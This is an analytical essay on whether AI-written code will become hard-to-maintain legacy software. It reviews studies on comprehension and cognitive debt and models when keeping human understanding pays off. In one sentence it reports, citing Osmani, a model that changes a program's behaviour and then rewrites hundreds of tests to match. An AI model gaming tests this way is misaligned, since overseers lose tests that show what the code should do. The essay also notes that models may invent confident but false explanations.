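An agency could also use the tools to decide what to ask its staff before they leave. Suppose a model extracts 3,000 rules from a benefit system and matches 2,700 of them to a statute or a manual. If each of the other 300 takes two hours of interviews and file searches, investigating them all would take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. The agency needs to do the interviews before the people who know the answers retire, but it can leave the translation until the models improve.

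## Do these cases predict what will happen to AI-built systems?

The tools that explain old code also write new code, faster than people can read it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In *Are we vibe coding our way to a new legacy crisis?*, Aldana cites Anthropic's finance chief, who put the figure at over 90 percent, and warns that AI may create the next generation of legacy systems, only much faster. (Vibe coding means having AI generate a program from a description.) Aldana works for Appian, which sells a platform for building business software, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

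The argument from precedent has four premises:

1. People will lose their understanding of AI-built systems, meaning software whose code AI models mostly wrote, or will never gain it.
2. Some of these systems will later need an urgent change.
3. Regaining the understanding at that point will be expensive.
4. Keeping the systems understandable all along would have cost less.

If all four are true, organisations should pay now for people to understand the code that AI writes.

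Addy Osmani, a software engineer, popularized the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between the code that exists and the code that people understand. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) argues that this gap is more dangerous than technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in the code cause later, because clean code and passing tests give false confidence. Code review used to make a second person understand each change, but now a junior engineer can generate code faster than a senior engineer can check it.

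Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, describes "cognitive debt", which she says lies in developers' minds rather than in the code. She builds on Naur's view that a program is a theory its programmers hold, and adds that usually many people each hold only fragments of it. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she also describes "intent debt", a lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons. In the cannery example, the state has cognitive debt because nobody there can explain the divisor of 12, and intent debt because nobody wrote down the settlement.

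Others compare AI-built systems with COBOL directly. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, give undocumented COBOL and the two-digit year as examples of technical debt, and liken AI-generated code to borrowing at a much higher interest rate. Paul Vigna of American Banker, as summarised in Playtech's *Anthropic avertizează asupra unei noi probleme provocate de AI*, mentions bank systems whose builders have left. Pacheco (2026), in *Comprehension Trap*, claims that modernisation is 80 percent comprehension and 20 percent typing, and that AI speeds up the typing. He gives no source for the percentages.

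These comparisons are weaker than they seem. Anderson and colleagues cite the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on Y2K repairs, but finding out what the code did probably accounted for only a fifth or a quarter of the cost of repairing software.

### Who rejects the argument

Some people expect AI to maintain the code that AI wrote. If a model can find a fault, repair it and test the repair, nobody has to understand the program first. A developer told Anderson and colleagues that a model trained on a program's logic could reduce technical debt quickly. Engineers may already be starting to work this way. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), which surveyed engineers on how programming with AI differs from programming without it, suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant.

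A bolder version of this view is that nobody needs to maintain the code, because a model can write a new program from the specification whenever the rules change. Naur preferred starting over to reviving a dead program, and AI makes starting over much cheaper.

Osmani replies that a specification never settles every decision. Suppose it requires the program to pay half of a worker's average weekly wage, in whole dollars. A worker who earned $7,813 in a 13-week quarter averaged $601 a week, and half of that is $300.50. If the old program rounded up and the new one rounds down, her benefit falls from $301 to $300. Both programs follow the specification, but she may still appeal. A parallel run would reveal the difference, but somebody would still have to decide which result is right.

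Law, whose company sells debugging tools, raises a more practical objection in *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering*. Agents that debug a complex program often work from its source code, logs and documents, so they have to guess what it did when it ran. Better records of what the program did could remove much of this problem.

Another objection is that nobody ever fully understood large systems, so AI has taken nothing away. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) partly agree. They say developers have always reused libraries and copied code without fully understanding them, but think AI has changed the scale and speed of this. They therefore define cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand for present or future work.

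The two definitions can give very different amounts of debt for the same code. Suppose a company runs 100,000 lines of code and its staff understand 60,000. The comprehension debt is 40,000 lines by Osmani's definition. If those lines produce a report that nobody will ever change, Tavantzis and colleagues would count hardly any debt. Their definition is better for estimating costs but harder to apply, because a company seldom knows in advance which lines it will have to change.

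### Do people understand the code that AI writes for them?

Anthropic tested this with 52 software engineers, most of them junior, for the paper *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. All had used Python at least once a week for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

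The engineers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic calls it 17 percent. It was largest on questions about finding errors. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

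| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

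The table can't establish Osmani's conclusion that the way people use the tool, rather than the tool itself, destroys understanding. The groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been better engineers to begin with.

Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate the harm. But the quiz tested what people had learned about a library, Trio, a few minutes earlier, and an engineer can know Trio poorly and still understand why her own program works as it does.

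Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, addressed the question more directly by asking people about their own programs. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered 12 questions about the code they had submitted, such as which functions it contained or what would happen if a certain line changed.

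Students who used the agent built better pages than those who used the chatbot, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user scored lower than nearly four fifths of the chatbot users.

Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the chatbot for help. The former agent users did slightly better, but they had started with more complete pages. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, the former agent users did worse. This is a small version of premise 3, since the agent gave the students better code that was harder for them to change. However, the students worked on an unfamiliar task for under an hour, and the agent used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

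AI does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of experiments, discusses Anthropic's result alongside a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes. In that trial, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which appears to report the same trial, found a smaller gain one week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. The trial did not involve code, but it weakens the claim that AI must reduce understanding.

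Evidence from real projects is weaker. Storey taught a course in which students started companies. By week 7 or 8, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that she had encouraged the students to use AI to move faster and that they had "lost the plot".

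This evidence comes from a teacher's account of one team, with no similar team that worked without AI to compare it with. Student projects also got stuck in this way before AI. The teacher has since changed her diagnosis slightly. In February 2026 she wrote that the team had built up cognitive debt faster than technical debt, and in March she added intent debt.

Anderson and colleagues interviewed developers and managers in industries from insurance to defence. One interviewee said that a junior engineer with AI can write code as fast as a senior one but lacks a sense of what problems the code is causing. The article appeared in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in August 2025, so the interviews predate most current coding agents. It doesn't give the number of interviews, which recorded what people believed and didn't test how well they could explain their code.

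Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 articles, posts and preprints, mostly by practitioners. Some of the writers describe getting lost in their own projects or approving changes they had not fully read. The researchers give no counts because they aimed to describe the problem rather than measure it. They searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so teams that understand their AI-written code would hardly appear in the results.

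It is therefore plausible that people who hand over the whole job to AI won't understand the software, and both coding experiments support this. Nobody has yet followed professional teams for years to see whether they know less about their systems than they used to. Anthropic's 80 percent figure doesn't settle this either, because an engineer may have designed the code that Claude wrote and read it carefully.

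### Will AI-built systems need urgent changes?

Much AI-written code will never need to be understood in depth. Tavantzis and colleagues mention practitioners who accept a shallower understanding of prototypes because they expect to throw them away. Willison says that if code only fetches data from a database and passes it on, he can try it, glance at it and guess how it works. But he thinks not understanding the core of an application becomes a problem, because people can no longer plan changes to it with confidence.

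The two-digit year showed how hard it is to predict which programs will last. A company that builds a quick tool to track refunds may find five years later that its accounts depend on that tool.

A benefit system that ran from 1975 to 2025 would have had to handle two emergencies, the year 2000 and the relief programmes of 2020. That suggests a chance of about 1 in 25 each year that a system will need urgent changes. This rate is rough, because it comes from choosing the two famous cases and leaves out court rulings, security holes and smaller changes in the law.

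AI-built systems also have no known common deadline like 1 January 2000. This would make their emergencies cheaper, since an organisation could hire help while others didn't need it. That could change if one popular model repeated the same mistake in thousands of programs, but there is no evidence of this so far.

The premise is safe to assume for systems that pay people, keep accounts or apply laws, whoever writes the code. It is false for much small and short-lived software, so it does not support a rule for everything AI writes.

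### What happens to the code after people accept it

If AI-written code is harder to maintain, other people should have more trouble changing it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, different developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

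Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the second group took or in the quality of the result. This is the best evidence against the third premise, but it's limited. Everyone in the second phase inherited unfamiliar code and had to recover some understanding of it, so the experiment shows only that AI did not noticeably add to that work. It doesn't show how much faster the original developers would have been. Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents became common, and they name cognitive debt as a risk for later studies to examine.

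In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files that AI agents had created with 508 that people had created in the same 100 public projects. The AI files received 1,543 later changes and the human files 1,695. In the first month, the AI files received about half as many changes as the human files. Bug fixes made up 12 percent of the changes to AI files and 17 percent of the changes to human files.

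These results look good for AI, but Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may avoid changing code they don't understand, and that some of the files may never run. A COBOL benefit program that everyone is afraid to touch would also have few changes and few recorded bug fixes.

Another way to compare the code is to follow individual lines and record when somebody changes them. Xia and Miller did this in 182 projects and found a hazard ratio of 1.11, which means that, at any moment, an AI-written line that had survived so far was 11 percent more likely to be changed than a similar human-written one. This difference was not significant. For changes that fixed defects, however, the ratio was 1.49.

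Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, describe that study and several others with conflicting results. To find out why the results conflict, they followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from human-supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unchanged longer than code written by people.

For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, the result depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across projects and treated each line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner. But one edit often changes many lines, and when the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. None of the comparisons within a project showed a difference.

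The bug-fix result is also fragile, because it depends on how researchers classify the purpose of each change. Using simple keyword rules, researchers found that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than they changed human-written code. They found no such difference when they used language models, which agreed much better with human judgements.

Both teams found that people, rather than AI agents, made most of the later changes to the agents' code. Sawada and colleagues put the share at 83 percent. They identified agents by the name attached to each change, so that figure probably includes some work that people did with AI. The agents' code dates from December 2024 to July 2025, and with newer models the share may already be lower.

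Measures of the code itself are less favourable. Sawada and colleagues cite He and others, who found that warnings from code-checking tools rose 30 percent and code complexity rose 41 percent after projects adopted AI agents. Aldana writes that technical debt increases by "30–41 per cent". This range probably combines the two figures, neither of which measures technical debt.

ITPro's *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* reports a survey in which more than half of IT leaders expected AI-built applications to take at least 20 percent of their innovation budget within two years. The survey came from Appian, Aldana's employer, and the figure doesn't measure actual spending.

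Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) write that it is still unknown whether the problems AI introduces persist, get fixed or accumulate. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for a study, also describes the long-term effects as not well enough understood. The oldest code in the comparisons above was barely a year or two old, while the COBOL that caused trouble in New Jersey had accumulated about forty years of changes.

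### How AI-built systems differ from COBOL

**Nobody may ever have known the reasons for some choices in an AI-built system.** The programmer who wrote the cannery exception knew about the lawsuit, and the state could have telephoned her for years after she retired. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues says that an engineer who leaves still has memories and notes, but the knowledge in an AI coding session disappears when the session ends. There may be nobody who can explain a choice that a model made unasked, like the placeholder of 64 in Bun, and this makes AI-built systems worse than the precedents. Rules that a person asked for are in much the same position as those in older systems, because that person knows why she asked until she leaves or forgets.

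**A new model can read the old model's code.** If a model's knowledge of the code is already lost when the session ends, little more is lost when the AI company withdraws the model, and its successor can probably read the code at least as well. Withdrawing a model would then differ from the retirement of a COBOL programmer, which makes the COBOL cases a weaker precedent for AI-built systems. The organisation does become dependent on a supplier, and one practitioner complains that work which once took a keyboard and a text editor now takes a subscription.

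If AI cuts the cost of understanding a line of code by 90 percent and the organisation ends up with ten times as many lines, the total cost is unchanged. Anderson and colleagues cite an analysis by the company GitClear that found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks of code between 2020 and 2024. Duplication matters in an emergency because a rule that appears in eight places has to be corrected eight times. According to LeadDev, a later study by GitClear and GitKraken found that developers' reworking of legacy code had fallen by 74 percent since 2023. Neither finding proves that AI caused the change. The total cost of understanding the code could rise or fall, depending on whether the volume of code grows faster than the cost of reading each line falls.

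**The instructions given to the AI may be kept.** An analyst might tell a model, "Divide by 12 for employer 4410, because the settlement excludes its unpaid week." If the agency keeps that prompt with the code, it has a better record than the programmer left in 1984. Tavantzis and colleagues describe teams that store design decisions in the project or extract them from conversations with agents. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that links users' needs, decisions, code and tests in a guided path. AI tools flag parts that may be out of date, and people decide what belongs in the path.

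These records could make AI-built systems much easier to recover than COBOL systems, if organisations keep them. Tests need more care. Osmani describes a model that changes a program's behaviour and then updates hundreds of tests to match. The tests still pass, but they no longer show what the program was originally supposed to do.

**An explanation can be convincing but wrong.** Old manuals could be out of date, but a COBOL program could not invent a reason for a rule. A practitioner in the same review warns that an AI may confidently make one up. If one model writes the code, the tests and the explanation, they may match because they all contain the same mistake.

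The organisation therefore needs an independent check. It can check what the code does by running the program on cases whose correct answers come from elsewhere, such as payments that a claims manager has worked out by hand. It needs a document or a person to confirm why a rule exists. This extra work makes AI-built systems somewhat more expensive to recover than the low cost of explanations suggests.

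The differences make the third premise doubtful as a general claim. The older cases give it little support, because lost understanding accounted for only a modest part of the trouble in each. One practitioner says that a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system, but that delay is a crisis only if something important has stopped working. Recovering lost understanding is most likely to be expensive when the system is large and important, nobody recorded why it was built the way it was, and the change can't wait.

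### When does it pay to keep understanding a system?

The fourth premise depends on a calculation that an organisation can make for itself. Let $k$ be the yearly cost of keeping people's understanding of a system up to date. Let $h$ be the chance in any year that the system needs an urgent change, and $R$ the extra cost of making that change without the understanding, including any damage from mistakes and delay. Keeping the understanding pays if

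$$k < h \times R$$

As an illustration, suppose $k$ is $0.2 million, roughly the cost of one programmer, and $h$ is 1 in 20. Then $R$ has to exceed $4 million, which at $100 an hour is 40,000 hours, or 20 people for a year. Extra programming time alone will seldom cost that much in a small or medium-sized system, but wrong or late payments to thousands of people easily could.

Union Pacific's Y2K work gives a rough comparison. Its COBOL conversion would have cost about $17.5 million at typical rates. The recovery cost, at a fifth to a quarter of that, would have been between $3.5 million and $4.4 million, which is close to the break-even point if one programmer could have kept up an understanding of 12 million lines. But the railway would have needed several programmers, and their salaries would probably have exceeded the expected saving from urgent changes.

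AI can lower $k$ by summarising each change, so a person can keep up with the system more quickly. It can also lower $R$ by helping people catch up later. Suppose $R$ starts at $5 million and $h$ stays at 1 in 20.

| What AI does | $k$ | $R$ | $h \times R$ | Does keeping the understanding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 | $5 million | $250,000 | Yes, by $50,000 a year |
| Halves $k$ | $100,000 | $5 million | $250,000 | Yes, by $150,000 |
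| Halves $R$ | $200,000 | $2.5 million | $125,000 | No, it loses $75,000 |
| Halves both | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $125,000 | Yes, by $25,000 |
| Halves $k$ and cuts $R$ by 80% | $100,000 | $1 million | $50,000 | No, it loses $50,000 |

If AI lowers both costs in the same proportion, the decision stays the same and less money depends on it. People who expect AI to maintain everything are in effect predicting that $R$ will fall much further than $k$. Osmani instead expects the growing volume of code to raise $R$.

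The formula leaves out two things. People who understand a system also make ordinary changes faster. If that saves $50,000 a year, the net cost of keeping the understanding falls to $150,000, and $R$ has to exceed only $3 million. But understanding may prevent only half of the extra cost of an emergency, and without the $50,000 saving, $R$ would then have to exceed $8 million.

The answer also depends on how much understanding of its software the organisation wants to keep. Storey suggests that teams may want at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before users receive it. Suppose agents produce 10,000 lines a week and a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour. Reading them all takes 25 hours a week, which at $100 an hour costs about $115,000 over a working year of 46 weeks, and each additional agent adds to the cost. That may well be worth paying for the core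 of a payment system, but it almost certainly isn't for an internal report.

Recording who asked for each change and why is much cheaper. At ten minutes each, notes on 500 changes a year take about 83 hours and cost about $8,300. With $h$ at 1 in 20, the notes pay for themselves if they would save more than about $167,000 in an emergency.

The fourth premise is therefore convincing for writing down the reasons behind the code in any system likely to last, and for having people closely read the parts where a mistake would do serious harm, but it is unproven for the rest of the code. Better models will probably keep making it easier to find out what a program does, so an organisation can often postpone that work. But they can't recover a reason that nobody recorded, so it is worth spending ten minutes to write it down.
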